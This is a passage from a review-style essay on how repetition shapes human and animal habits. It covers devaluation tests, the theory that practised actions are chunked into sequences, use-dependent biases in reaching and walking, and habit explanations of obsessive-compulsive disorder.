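Pool and colleagues later ran the snack task in several laboratories. According to Nebe and colleagues, they too found no difference between people who completed two sessions in one day and people who completed twelve over three days. But Pool and colleagues concluded that most people were already acting out of habit after two sessions, whereas in the New York experiment even the one-day group responded to devaluation. Nebe and colleagues' own participants also kept pressing for the devalued snack after two sessions. As in other snack tasks, this might come from incomplete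 devaluation rather than habit.

The various habit tasks may not measure the same thing. Nebe and colleagues compared six of them, including their two new tasks, the snack task, a contingency degradation task and a task that measures model-free learning. If a general tendency to form habits affected all six, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. The strongest correlation was −0.09 between scores based on choices and 0.20 between scores based on response times. None of the task scores predicted how habitual people said they were in everyday life. Nebe and colleagues did not measure whether a person would get a similar score on the same task twice, so unreliable measurement could partly explain these results. Either way, someone who passes a devaluation test may still have a repetition bias.

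### Does time pressure explain the failures?

A habit may produce an answer before a person has time to work out what they want. In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues found that people revert to an old, practised rule when they must respond fast, even though they follow the new rule when they have longer. Wagner and colleagues take this to mean that habits dominate fast actions and that goal-directed control takes over if there is enough time. If so, extra training might strengthen a habit that experimenters miss because people override it before responding.

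The time limits in the failed experiments fit this explanation. According to Nebe and colleagues, goals can take up to about 600 milliseconds to overrule a habit. People had 750 milliseconds to press a pedal in the shock and noise experiments, and one second in the test with coins. In the snack tests, they could press as often as they liked for 20 seconds at a time.

Another task that Nebe and colleagues used, originally by Luque and colleagues, shows how a habit might slow people down without changing their choices. People learned to exchange cookies for diamonds worth different numbers of points, and the experimenters then made one kind of diamond worthless. Participants switched to the diamond that still earned points, but took longer than they had to make their usual response. This delay could come from overcoming a habit or from using a less practised rule.

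But time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The coin experiment used a fast test because its designers expected speed to expose habits, and practice still had no effect, although one second may have been too slow. Repetition also had an effect in tasks with longer deadlines: Nebe and colleagues gave people 800 milliseconds to choose a shape, and Legler and colleagues gave them six seconds to choose a route. Reward gave people limited guidance in both tasks, because the key options were equally rewarded in the first and the best route was hard to work out in the second.

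The size of the repetition effect may matter as much as the time available. In Nebe and colleagues' analysis, people choose the better shape 91% of the time when its advantage in points is one standard deviation. This falls to 88% if they have also chosen the worse shape more often in the past, again by one standard deviation. A devaluation test sets repetition against a large difference in value, so an effect of this size would be easy to miss. The failed experiments typically had 24 to 38 people per group, enough to detect a moderate effect but not one this small.

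Another limitation of time-pressure experiments is that the answers people repeat when they first practise a rule are also the correct ones. An old answer that returns under pressure could therefore come from habit strength or from a stored value. Nebe and colleagues' design could help to separate the two. If people's preference for the pentagon over the equally valuable circle grew as the deadline shortened, repetition would explain the preference better than points would, and random guessing would not produce it.

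The experiments are also short compared with everyday life. Wagner and colleagues point out that their participants formed a habit over minutes to hours, not weeks or months. The studies that failed to find an effect of training covered only a few days of laboratory practice, so someone who has made coffee in the same kitchen for years may behave differently.

### Do habits serve goals?

Psychologists also disagree about whether a habit depends on a person's current goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska hold that habitual behaviour serves goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that situations activate habits regardless of a person's goals.

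Whether a habit serves a goal is a separate question from whether reward values are part of it. Even the value-free habits in Miller and colleagues' model mostly serve a goal at first, because the goal-directed system usually chose the actions that became habitual. Wood, Mazar and Neal claim that once a habit exists, the situation can trigger it even when it no longer serves that goal.

Wagner and colleagues' conflict trials seem to support that claim. The participants were trying to earn points and knew that the next key in the sequence led to a worse position, yet some were still drawn to that key. A defender of the other view could say that the participants also had the goal of beating the 600-millisecond deadline, which following the sequence helped them do on most trials. Some people seemed to hold the habit back, but this does not settle the matter, because a goal can restrain a habit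 whether or not the habit needed a goal to become active.

It is hard to show that an action serves no goal, because a researcher can nearly always find one it might serve. A person who flicks a switch under a dead bulb may want light and have forgotten that the bulb is dead. A better test would be to remind people about the bulb just before they reach for the switch. If they still flicked it as often, forgetting would no longer explain the action, and anyone who holds that habits depend on goals would need to identify another goal it served.

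Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions of "habit". Nebe and colleagues note that researchers may define a habit by its cause, such as frequent past choices, or by its failure to respond to a change in reward. A preference for the pentagon is a habit by the first definition. To test whether it meets the second, experimenters would have to stop rewarding choices of the pentagon and see whether people kept choosing it. Legler and colleagues avoid the issue by calling their result a repetition bias and stating that they did not set out to test how habits form.

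## What becomes habitual: a single response, a sequence or a goal?

Most of the models described so far treat a habit as one response to one situation, such as pressing a lever in a particular box. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, argue that practice instead joins actions into sequences, or chunks, which the agent stores and starts as a unit. In their model, a goal-directed system chooses the chunk, and the agent then performs its actions in order without checking the result of each one.

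Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of a person who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision launches a sequence of walking to the crossing point, looking left and crossing. The goal-directed system takes over again when the person chooses from the menu. In a country where cars come from the right, the same person might still look left first, even after choosing the restaurant carefully.

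The theory has no arbiter, because chunks and single actions are all options for the same goal-directed system.

### When is a chunk worth forming?

Running a chunk saves the time that the agent would spend on checking the situation and choosing again. The risk is that the next action in the chunk is sometimes the wrong one. In Dezfouli and Balleine's rule, the agent joins two actions if

expected loss from not checking < average reward per second × seconds saved

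The expected loss is the average of V(s′) − Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the situation that the first action leads to, Q(s′, a′) is the value of taking the second action, a′, there, and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. If the second action is always the best one, the loss is zero.

Suppose that pressing a lever turns on a light half the time and sounds a tone half the time. After the light, the rat does best to go to the food tray. After the tone, some other action would earn 0.1 of a pellet more. A rat that always goes to the tray without checking the signal loses an average of 0.05 of a pellet per press. In the simulations, the agent takes 400 milliseconds to choose an action by planning and 100 milliseconds to produce the next action in a chunk, so using the chunk saves 0.3 seconds. If the rat earns a pellet every 10 seconds, that time is worth 0.03 of a pellet and the rat should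 keep checking. If it earns a pellet every 5 seconds, the time is worth 0.06 of a pellet and the rat should use the chunk, even if it has practised the two actions equally often in both cases.

Practice still matters, because the agent has to learn how large the loss is. It starts with a high estimate and lowers it slowly, using the reward prediction error that follows the second action. This error averages zero if the action was the best available and is negative otherwise. Suppose the estimate starts at one pellet, the learning rate is 0.01 and the second action is always best. The estimate falls below 0.06 after 280 repetitions and below 0.03 after 349, so the rat on the richer schedule forms the chunk sooner. An agent that earned nothing would never form it, whereas a repetition learner's habit would grow at the same rate with or without reward.

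The rule fits the finding that rats pressed more for a devalued food after training on the richer of two schedules. But when rats earn pellets at the same rate on interval and ratio schedules, the time saved is worth the same on both, so the rule does not explain why interval schedules still produce habits more readily. Dezfouli and Balleine leave the effect of schedules to future work.

### Where the pellet falls in the chunk

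In the 2012 simulation, the rat presses the lever, goes to the tray, eats and presses again. After long training, it joins going to the tray and the next press into one chunk, with the pellet arriving in the middle. The goal-directed system evaluates the chunk by its total past reward and the situation in which it ends. Devaluing the pellet by making the rat ill away from the lever changes neither, so the rat goes on choosing the chunk, and each visit to the tray triggers another press. The simulated rat cut its pressing at once if it had made 3,000 choices before devaluation, but not if it had made 9,000.

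If a chunk consisted only of pressing the lever and then going to the tray, its last step would deliver the pellet, so the goal-directed system would take the pellet's new value into account and the rat should press less. Balleine and Dezfouli accept this, but suggest that the overtrained rat's chunk is longer and includes turning to the lever, pressing, entering the tray, leaving it and turning to the lever again. Whether the rat keeps pressing after devaluation therefore depends on where the chunk begins and ends, which an experimenter cannot tell from the number of presses.

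In 2009 Ostlund and colleagues taught rats to press two levers in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats less often performed the sequence that earned it. The chunking theory predicts this for an outcome at the end of a chunk. In 2019 Halbout and colleagues looked at what rats did straight after each press. Devaluation reduced presses followed by a visit to the food tray less than it reduced presses on their own. This supports the idea that chunked presses are more habitual. But the pellet comes at the end of the press and visit, so the result is hard for the theory to explain unless those two actions belonged to a longer chunk.

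The theory also predicts that once a rat has launched the chunk "press, then go to the tray", it will go to the tray even without the click that normally announces a pellet, because the press triggers the visit. If the experimenter sounds the click when the rat has not pressed, the rat has not launched the chunk, so it should decide by planning whether to visit the tray. After devaluation, it should stay away. Cached values and habit strengths are attached to situations, so a learner that uses either should visit the tray whenever it hears the click, whatever it did before.

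### Omission and long tests

Dezfouli and Balleine developed the theory because they thought cached values could not explain how overtrained rats respond when pressing becomes harmful. They trained 32 rats to press for sucrose, some for 120 deliveries and others for 360. Sucrose then came every 10 seconds without pressing, but for half of the rats each press postponed it by 10 seconds. The other half received sucrose at the same times whether or not they pressed. Only the moderately trained rats learned to press less when pressing delayed the sucrose. The effect of the delay differed significantly between the two training levels, so the conclusion does not depend only on failing to find a drop in pressing among overtrained rats.

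A learner with cached values should learn to stop pressing, since it experiences a delay whenever it presses and a reward whenever it stops. Cached values could still explain continued pressing if long, unchanging training slows later learning. They explain why pressing persists after the reward is devalued without any such slowing, which answers Dezfouli and Balleine's objection that slow learning cannot explain both results. The repetition model explains both if the arbiter gives a strong habit enough weight.

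The sequence and repetition accounts differ more clearly in their predictions for a long test without pellets. In the sequence account, a chunk breaks up once the average reward has fallen so far that the time the chunk saves is no longer worth much. The rat should therefore go back to planning and press more for wanted food than for unwanted food. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, report that this happened in overtrained rats. The overtrained rat simulated earlier with Miller and colleagues' model would have kept pressing. Schwöbel and colleagues' agent might return to planning, though, if it inferred from a run of missing pellets that the context had changed.

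If free pellets still arrive at the old rate, the average reward does not fall, so the simulated rat keeps pressing indefinitely. Dezfouli and Balleine note that this prediction is hard to test, because free food tends to suppress pressing anyway.

### Do people repeat an action or a pair of actions?

In the 2013 experiment, 15 people each completed 270 trials of a game much like the one in Gillan and colleagues' study, but with two choices per trial. A person first pressed one of two keys, each of which usually led to a particular slot machine, and then pressed one of the same two keys to play that machine. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2, and this probability could change at any time.

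Suppose someone playing Gillan and colleagues' game presses left, reaches the machine that left rarely leads to, presses right and wins. If they press left again on the next trial, this would count as a sign of model-free learning. But they could also be repeating the sequence "left, then right", which has just won.

Dezfouli and Balleine separated the two readings by looking at trials on which the person reached a different machine from the one on the previous trial. A win with the right key on one machine is no reason to press right on the other. Yet people who had just won and had repeated their first key also tended to repeat their second. They did not do this after changing their first key, so they were not just treating the right key as lucky. After a win, but not after a loss, they were also faster when they repeated both keys than when they repeated only the first. A model that chose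 between single actions and pairs of actions fitted the choices of 12 of the 15 people better than the best model that mixed planning with cached values.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe a similar result in rats, which repeated both presses of a rewarded pair even when the first press led somewhere unusual. But the effect depended on the task's design and did not appear in every test.

These results show that repeating a pair can look like following cached values. They are less informative about overtrained habits, because a single win was enough to make people repeat a pair. A learner that counted pairs regardless of reward would have repeated them after losses too. But people also tended to repeat their first key whatever had happened on the previous trial, and repetition models were built to explain this kind of tendency. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that their data do not exclude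 cached values, which could operate alongside the sequences or supply the value of each sequence.

### Running on without checking

Studies of monkeys provide more direct evidence that practised actions run without checking. According to Dezfouli and Balleine, Matsumoto and colleagues trained a monkey in 1999 to press three buttons as they lit up in a fixed order. When the experimenters lit a different third button, the monkey pressed the old one on the first trial and sometimes on the second. In other studies, well-practised monkeys pressed the next button before it lit up. Dezfouli and colleagues also mention a monkey that finished its sequence after the reward had arrived.

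A chunk, a sequence of actions stored as a single unit, can explain slips such as taking off one's socks after meaning to take off only one's shoes, or James's example of undressing to change for dinner and then getting into bed. Dezfouli and colleagues say that cached values do not predict such slips. A model that learns by repetition can predict them, however, if having just removed the shoes counts as the situation that triggers the next action. Wagner and colleagues' measure of habit strength similarly depended on the two previous key presses.

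Recordings from the dorsolateral striatum, a region that habits in rats appear to depend on, also suggest that the brain marks the start and end of a sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine summarise a 1999 study in which Jog, Graybiel and colleagues overtrained rats to run through a T-shaped maze. Early on, neurons were active throughout the run, but with practice they became active mainly at the first and last responses. In 2010 Jin and Costa found neurons in the same region that responded to the first or last press when animals had to make a fixed number of presses for food. This activity did not depend on timing or on the value of the action.

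These signals indicate that the brain treats a run of actions as having a beginning and an end. They do not show whether reward rate or repetition joined the actions, and none of these recordings involved devaluing the outcome. The region's role in running a sequence is also disputed. In 2010 Desmurget and Turner blocked its main output in monkeys, and the animals' reactions within a practised sequence did not slow. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that a chunk could still take control without this output, and that blocking it should produce errors rather than delays, as it did.

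The theory suits tasks with clear steps better than tasks in which a rat can press a lever at any time. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that when pressing is free, a chunk has no obvious start or end. It instead models behaviour as a network of activities that the animal moves between. Dezfouli and Balleine avoid the problem by treating a whole bout of presses as one action, but leave open whether their rule also explains how a bout forms.

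### Counting whole sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine's rule has trouble explaining the experiments that held reward constant. Nebe and colleagues' volunteers slightly preferred the shapes they had chosen more often, although the shapes were worth the same and each choice took one key press, so there was no sequence to save time on and no difference in reward for a planner to follow. The rule also does not explain why people in Collins's data repeated wrong answers. Repetition of single actions, however, cannot explain why a person presses the old second key on a new machine only after a win.

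Balleine and Dezfouli object to storing sequences without values, because rats trained on two orders of presses did care which food each order earned. This objection applies to a habit system that acts alone. A rat could instead plan and also count how often it has performed each pair of presses, as Schwöbel and colleagues' agent counts actions. Say it has pressed left then right 50 times and right then left 50 times, but has never pressed the same lever twice in a row. If every count started at 1, the prior is 0.49 for each trained pair and 0.01 for each untrained pair. The experimenters then devalue the food earned by left then right. If planning now gives this pair a weight of 0.2, the other trained pair 0.6 and each untrained pair 0.1, multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives 75% for right then left, 25% for left then right, and less than 1% for the two untrained pairs together.

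The simulated rat is sensitive to the value of each sequence, even though its counts contain no values. If it also ran the chosen pair of presses without checking in between, it would not respond to anything that changed between them. Legler and colleagues' model counted routes in much the same way.

Counting sequences also lets an agent reuse old plans. A planner with two options at each of ten steps faces 1,024 possible routes. If it considers only the three routes it has used often, it compares only three endings, but it will miss a better route that it has never tried. Balleine and Dezfouli likewise expect agents to rely more on sequences as planning becomes more complex. However, an agent that follows the 2012 rule keeps the sequences that save valuable time, while one that counts keeps those it has used most.

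### Can a goal become habitual?

Cushman and Morris proposed in 2015 that people may choose a goal out of habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone with a habit of exercising may walk to a gym one day and look up a running route the next. The actions differ, so neither a stored response nor a stored sequence describes the habit.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested whether reward can produce such a habit. On each trial, 86 people saw a field of moving shapes, and a symbol told them whether to judge colour, shape or direction of motion. They answered with the same two keys under all three rules, so neither key was tied to a particular rule. For six blocks of 96 trials, correct answers earned money 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the other two. After a six-minute break, people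 completed two more blocks, knowing they could earn nothing.

People were still more accurate and about 1.7% faster under the rule that had been highly rewarded. The gain in accuracy would raise a score of 74% to about 77%. Ballard and colleagues also tested whether the rewarded rule interfered with the others, as a habit should. They compared how well people applied a rule when it alternated with the rewarded rule and when it alternated with the remaining one. They found no reliable evidence that the rewarded rule reduced flexibility.

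The lasting advantage therefore lacks the feature that makes a habit harmful. People were also told which rule to apply on every trial, so the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal rather than which goal they would choose. Balleine and Dezfouli object to the idea of habitual goals on other grounds. They argue that a habit consists of particular movements, and that an agent trying to bring about a state of the world is goal-directed by definition. On their view, past experience may influence which goal an agent selects, but this happens within the goal-directed system.

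This dispute is partly about words, but a habitual movement and a habitual goal would lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone opens a social media app whenever they are bored, and a researcher moves the icon to another part of the screen. If the habit is a movement, they would tap the old spot, and if it is a goal, they would look for the icon.

Repetition could not have produced the advantage that Ballard and colleagues found, because people practised the three rules equally often. Experimenters could test whether repetition can make a goal habitual by paying equally for all three rules and cueing one far more often. If people could later choose which rule to apply, and preferred the one they had used most, a record of past goals would explain the preference better than a record of past rewards.

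## Does practising a movement pull later movements towards it?

Repetition also affects how people carry out a chosen action. After someone reaches in one direction many times, their later reaches lean that way, even when they aim elsewhere. Movement researchers call this use-dependent learning, and they call the lean a use-dependent bias.

The bias appears even in involuntary movements. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse through the scalp activates the part of the brain that controls movement and makes a muscle twitch. Classen and colleagues reported in 1998 that practice can change the direction of such a twitch in the thumb. *Reversal of TMS-induced motor twitch by training* (Giacobbe, Volpe and colleagues, 2011) describes how a single session of repeated thumb movements is enough to make the pulse move the thumb in the practised direction. The person doesn't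 choose the twitch, so a change of goal cannot explain the shift.

Practising a movement may pull later movements towards it even when the practice is only imagined. In *An acute session of motor imagery training induces use-dependent plasticity*, Ruffino, Gaveau and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine moving their thumb at 90° to its original twitch. Afterwards the twitch had shifted an average of 44° towards the imagined direction, compared with −1° in a control group. The shift varied widely between people (±62°), but the result is hard to reconcile with any model that counts only completed actions as repetitions.

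### A reach that leans without a miss

Diedrichsen, White and colleagues (2010), in *Use-Dependent and Error-Based Learning of Motor Behaviors*, studied voluntary reaches towards a wide target. A reach could start out a little to the left or right and still succeed, so people had no reason to correct its direction. The experimenters then guided each person's hand along a path tilted by 8° from the previous direction. When people next moved by themselves, their reaches leaned towards the tilted path.

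The simplest model of this bias stores one direction, w, and moves it a fraction of the way towards each movement the person makes:

w_new = w + F × (x − w)

Here x is the direction of the latest movement and F is the learning rate. The equation has the same form as the habit-strength update, except that x is a direction instead of a 1 or a 0. Wood, Morton and Kim (2021), in *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, report an average learning rate of 0.038 for the 2010 study. At that rate, one movement along a path tilted by 8° shifts the stored direction by 0.3°, eighteen shift it by about 4°, and fifty by nearly 7°.

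Error-based learning, the more familiar kind of motor learning, works differently. *Error-based and reinforcement learning in basketball free throw shooting* describes the standard account, in which the brain predicts what a planned movement will feel and look like and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, there is no error signal and nothing changes. In simplified form,

s_new = s + C × (p − x)

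where s is a learned correction, p is the planned direction and C is the learning rate. Someone who moves exactly as planned learns nothing from this rule, but the movement still pulls the use-dependent store towards itself.

When a force pushes the hand off course, the two rules shift the next reach in opposite directions. If someone plans a reach straight ahead and a force turns it 8° to the right, error-based learning with C at 0.2 shifts the next reach 1.6° to the left, against the force, while use-dependent learning shifts it 0.3° to the right.

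Diedrichsen and colleagues found both effects in one experiment by physically constraining the direction in which people could actively reach. After they removed the constraint, reaches first veered away from the constrained direction, as error-based learning predicts, and then veered towards it for longer. This pattern would arise if reaches combined a correction that people learn and forget quickly with a bias that they learn and forget slowly.

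*The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* notes that use-dependent learning shows up readily in directions that don't affect success, but is much weaker or absent in directions that do. People may still acquire a bias towards the practised movement in directions that affect success, with error-based learning cancelling it. Experiments that hide people's movements from them can therefore reveal a bias that people would soon correct if they could see their misses.

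### Does the spread of recent targets matter?

In a series of reaching experiments, Verstynen and Sabes (2011), in *How Each Movement Changes the Next*, varied where recent targets had appeared. When the targets clustered around one location, later reaches to that location became less variable, but reaches to other targets leaned further towards it. They explained both effects with Bayes' rule. The person combines a prior, built from recent targets, with an uncertain view of the current target:

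estimated direction = g × (average recent target) + (1 − g) × (current target as seen)

g = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_p²)

Here σ_p is the spread of the recent targets, and σ_s is the uncertainty of what the person sees. Suppose σ_s is 5° and a target appears 60° from the usual location. If σ_p is 7.5°, g is 0.31 and the reach leans 18° towards the usual location. If σ_p is 15°, g is 0.1 and the reach leans 6°. The tighter cluster also makes reaches more consistent, because the person relies less on an uncertain view of the target. The variation that comes from seeing the target falls from 5° to 3.5° with the tight cluster, and to 4.5° with the loose one.

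In the simple model with a fixed learning rate, the spread of the targets makes little difference as long as their average stays the same. Wood and colleagues compared the two accounts using 18 people on a treadmill. For 500 strides, people followed marks on a screen that made them take longer steps with the left leg than with the right. The average asymmetry was 22%, or steps of about 73 and 47 centimetres. The marks stayed fixed in one session, varied a little in another and varied widely in a third. The screen feedback then disappeared and the experimenters told people to walk normally for 750 strides.

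People did not immediately return to normal walking. In the first five strides, the remaining asymmetry depended on how consistent the practice had been, as the Bayesian account predicts. The difference between conditions soon faded, leaving a small, lasting asymmetry of similar size in all three, as the simpler model predicts. After seeing these results, Wood and colleagues showed that a single use-dependent process could produce both if it learned only from recent movements. This explanation still needs to be tested on new participants.

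The fuller version of the simple model also suggests why the asymmetry lasted. It keeps a fraction E of the old bias at each stride and adds F times the latest movement. Once people stop following the marks, the bias alone sets how they walk, so the latest movement equals the bias and

w_new = E × w + F × w = (E + F) × w

If E and F add up to 1, the bias never fades, because each biased stride is practice that maintains it. If they add up to 0.99, the bias halves about every 69 strides.

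### Planning one movement and making another

People who expect a target in its usual place may prepare a reach towards that place before the target appears. If the target then appears elsewhere and they start too soon, they will move partly or wholly in the prepared direction. This would look like use-dependent learning even if practice had not changed how they execute the movement.

In *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes*, Marinovic, Poh and colleagues (2017) varied how long people had to prepare a movement. Participants pushed with the wrist, without moving it, to send a cursor towards a target. They started each push in time with the last of four tones. Most targets appeared around one direction and a few appeared further away. When the target appeared only 150 milliseconds before the last tone, each 10° between the target and the usual direction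 added 5.6° of bias. With 500 milliseconds to prepare, it added 0.4°, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Marinovic and colleagues tested whether repetition still had an effect when people knew exactly where to push. On every trial, people pushed first towards one target and then towards a second, and they repeated each pair 11 times. The first push leaned towards the second target by up to about 6.5°, even though people had a full second to prepare. The bias was clear when the two targets were 30° to 120° apart and undetectable when they were nearly opposite.

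A final experiment separated the two sources of bias within the same trials. People pushed first towards one of three targets, most often the middle one, and then always towards a fixed target, which did not help them predict where the next trial's first push would go. Moving the fixed target by 45° shifted the first pushes towards it by 8° to 11°, however long people had to prepare. The pull towards the most common first target was much stronger when they had little time to prepare.

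Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociable use-dependent processes for volitional goal-directed reaching*, found that both biases also occur without a deadline for starting. One target appeared on 87% of trials and each of six others on about 2%. In the first experiment, ten people started each reach whenever they liked. In the second, 32 people had to wait half a second after seeing the target before reaching.

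| Distance of the rare target from the usual one | Average bias when people started at will | Average bias after a half-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.6° | 3.3° |
| 60° | 19.9° | 3.5° |
| 90° | 28.2° | 2.8° |

Reach directions in the first experiment had two peaks, which the averages hide. Many reaches went nearly to the rare target, others went towards the usual one, and some fell in between. When the targets were 90° apart, the average bias of 28.2° could arise if 29% of reaches went all the way to the usual target and the rest leaned towards it by only 3°. The reaches that started soonest had the largest bias. Tsay and colleagues found the same two peaks and the same link with quick starts when they re-analysed Verstynen and Sabes's data, so planning probably caused much of that well-known effect.

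There is some disagreement about what happens when people plan a movement in a hurry. Marinovic and colleagues found that the bias shrank steadily as preparation time grew, and argued that this ruled out a mixture of early guesses and late, accurate movements. The two peaks in the later study suggest that such a mixture does contribute, at least when people choose their own starting time.

The bias that remains after a wait does not fit the simple model either. If a stored direction pulled every reach by a fixed fraction of the angle between them, a target 90° away should produce three times as much bias as one 30° away, but the measured bias was about 3° in both cases. Repetition may strengthen nerve cells that respond best to movements near the practised direction, which would affect nearby movements but not opposite ones.

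In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, use-dependent biases disappeared when people moved quickly. This is another problem for the Bayesian account, because a mistaken belief about the target's location should affect fast and slow movements equally.

### Does reward matter?

In the half-second-wait experiment, one group saw the usual target turn green and grow, and heard a pleasant sound, whenever they reached it accurately. The other group got no feedback. The reward made people more accurate at the usual target but did not change the bias on reaches to other targets. The bias differed by 0.1° between the groups, with an uncertainty of 0.9°.

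This is some of the most direct evidence that repetition can change movement without help from reward, though Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may already have reached a ceiling in both groups. However, levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, increases the shift that practice produces in thumb twitches. The team speculates that a magnetic pulse makes many cells fire together and so recruits an unusually large share of those sensitive to dopamine. Other studies have found that reward does affect the planning bias, making people slower to abandon a rewarded direction.

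### Is a well-practised movement a habit or a skill?

Adrian Haith and John Krakauer, who study motor learning, distinguish habit from skill. Skill is the ability to carry out an intended action well, for instance faster or more accurately than before. Habit concerns which action a person selects, and it shows when they select the practised one even though their goal has changed. A pianist shows skill by playing a practised passage quickly and evenly, and habit by slipping into it while trying to play a different one.

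Practice can make a movement more consistent and also pull later movements towards it. *Movement speed is biased by prior experience* (Hammerbeck, Yousif and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people practised 25-centimetre reaches for three days at either a fast or a slow speed. On the fourth day, their speed at the trained movement varied less, which is an improvement if that speed is the goal. But when the time limit called for a different speed, their movements were biased towards the trained one.

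The gain in consistency and the bias may have separate causes. In the final wrist experiment, moving the fixed target changed the direction of people's pushes but had no detectable effect on how much the pushes varied. The experiment had 14 participants, and the study was not designed to measure variability. The result is still a reason for caution about the claim in *Biochemical Pathways of Neuroplasticity in Sport Skill Acquisition* (2026), a review, that use-dependent learning is the dominant process once an athlete has mastered the basics. The laboratory experiments show that repetition shifts movements by a few degrees, but not that it accounts for most of what an expert gains from practice.

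### Is this the same process as a habit of choice?

In both the planning bias and a habit of choice, a frequent response is a default that people can override if they have time. Old rules similarly resurface when people must respond quickly. But, as with Wagner and colleagues' hidden key sequence, people may be predicting where the target will appear rather than repeating a movement.

The execution bias depends more clearly on repetition, but it is less like a choice. A 3° shift moves the end of a 10-centimetre reach by about half a centimetre, which was the radius of the target in Tsay and colleagues' experiment. The bias could therefore turn a hit into a near miss, but it could not send the hand to a target 30° away. In Nebe and colleagues' experiment with shapes, by contrast, repetition changed which of two equally valuable options people picked.

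Biases in how people execute a movement and biases in what they choose develop over time courses that overlap too much to separate the two. The execution bias in the wrist experiments tended to grow within 11 trials, and the bias in speed was present after three days of training. People in the choice experiments repeated their errors after about a dozen presses and preferred familiar shapes after five days.

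A habit also needs a situation to trigger it. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) models choices by adding a separate record of past choices for each context to ordinary learning from reward. The execution bias, by contrast, spreads to targets people have rarely reached for, and practising the second push of a pair bends the first. A related effect does depend on the task. In *Neural substrates of duration serial dependence* (2026), 27 people reproduced durations, and their answers leaned towards the duration on the previous trial. An extra second on that trial lengthened their answer by about 0.13 seconds if they had just reproduced a duration, and by 0.03 seconds if they had just reproduced a direction. This concerns the timing of a response to something remembered, so it is only indirect evidence about reaching.

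Both kinds of bias can resist instruction. The treadmill walkers kept some of their asymmetry when told to walk normally, and some of Wagner and colleagues' participants pressed the next key in a sequence when another key would have earned more. But the walkers could no longer see their step lengths, while Wagner's participants knew which positions earned more. A fairer comparison would test people who, in both tasks, know about their bias and are trying to overcome it.

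Researchers have compared use-dependent learning with error-based learning, short preparation with long preparation, and rewarded practice with unrewarded practice. None of these movement experiments measured a habit of choice in the same people. The shared equation is weak evidence for a shared process, since any running average of past events has that form.

Guiding the hand, as Diedrichsen and colleagues did, could help test whether a single repetition process underlies both the movement bias and habits of choice. A device could carry people's hands to one of two equally rewarded targets hundreds of times, and to the other only rarely, before letting them choose freely. If one process underlies both, people should come to prefer the target their hand had visited more often, and those whose reaches leaned most towards it should prefer it most. If their reaches leaned towards it but they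 chose both targets equally often, the movement bias could exist without a habit of choice. People would also have to see both targets equally often, since otherwise they might prefer the one they had seen more.

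## Is compulsion a habit that has grown too strong?

In the experiments described so far, repetition made people lose a few points or shifted their aim by a few degrees. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), it can do far more harm. Some patients go on washing their hands after the skin has become raw, even though they report that the washing is excessive and achieves little. Clinicians call such acts compulsions, and the intrusive, distressing thoughts that usually accompany them obsessions.

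*Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) compares two explanations of compulsions. On the cognitive explanation, patients overestimate a danger and wash to reduce it, so the compulsion is a goal-directed action based on a bad estimate. On the habit explanation, which Gillan and Robbins favour, patients largely know what washing is worth but cannot act on that knowledge, because a sink or a door handle triggers the washing. They also suggest that compulsions may cause obsessions, since someone who keeps washing for no good reason may conclude that there is something to fear.

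Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed a similar theory of addiction, in which people first take a drug for its effects and later take it because the places and objects associated with it trigger a habit. Gillan and Robbins propose that some of the "wanting" that drug users describe may likewise be an explanation they give themselves for something they already do.

### What would repetition add?

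If habits are cached values, washing becomes a habit because relief from anxiety has rewarded it. In the repetition model, relief matters only because it gives the person a reason to start washing. After that, the habit can sustain itself even if washing brings no relief.

In models where repetition builds habits, a severe compulsion does not require abnormal learning. Suppose two people learn habits at the same rate of 0.01, but one washes at a certain sink 20 times a day and the other three times. After a week, their habit strengths are 0.76 and 0.19. After four weeks, the first person's is above 0.99 and the second's is 0.57.

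Frequent washing cannot be the whole explanation, because nurses wash their hands dozens of times a day and most of them do not develop a compulsion. A compulsion could come from unusually fast habit learning, an unusual number of repetitions, or a goal-directed system that only weakly opposes an ordinary habit. Laboratory tasks give patients and healthy people roughly the same amount of practice, so they can test for fast habit learning and weak control but reveal little about the effect of years of washing.

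### Slips of action

In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011) gave 21 patients and 30 healthy people a game with six boxes of fruit. A picture of a fruit on each box showed which of two keys would open it, and the correct key revealed another fruit inside, worth points. Each person practised with each box about a dozen times.

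Twenty people from each group then took a test of slips of action. At the start of each block, a screen showed two fruits that would now lose them a point. Boxes then appeared in quick succession, for one second each, and people had to open those with valuable fruit and leave the others alone.

| | Healthy people | Patients with OCD |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to boxes with valuable fruit | 72% | 77% |
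| Responses to boxes with devalued fruit | 40% | 64% |
| Knowledge of the correct key (out of 2) | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| Knowledge of the fruit inside (out of 2) | 1.43 | 0.78 |

Patients with more severe symptoms discriminated less between valuable and devalued fruit (a correlation of −0.56). The last two rows suggest that patients slipped because they had learned much less about what each key press produced, though they had learned which key to press as well as other participants. One patient said of the keys, "My hands knew what to do". A person who does not know which fruit is in the box cannot avoid the devalued one, even if their habits are weak.

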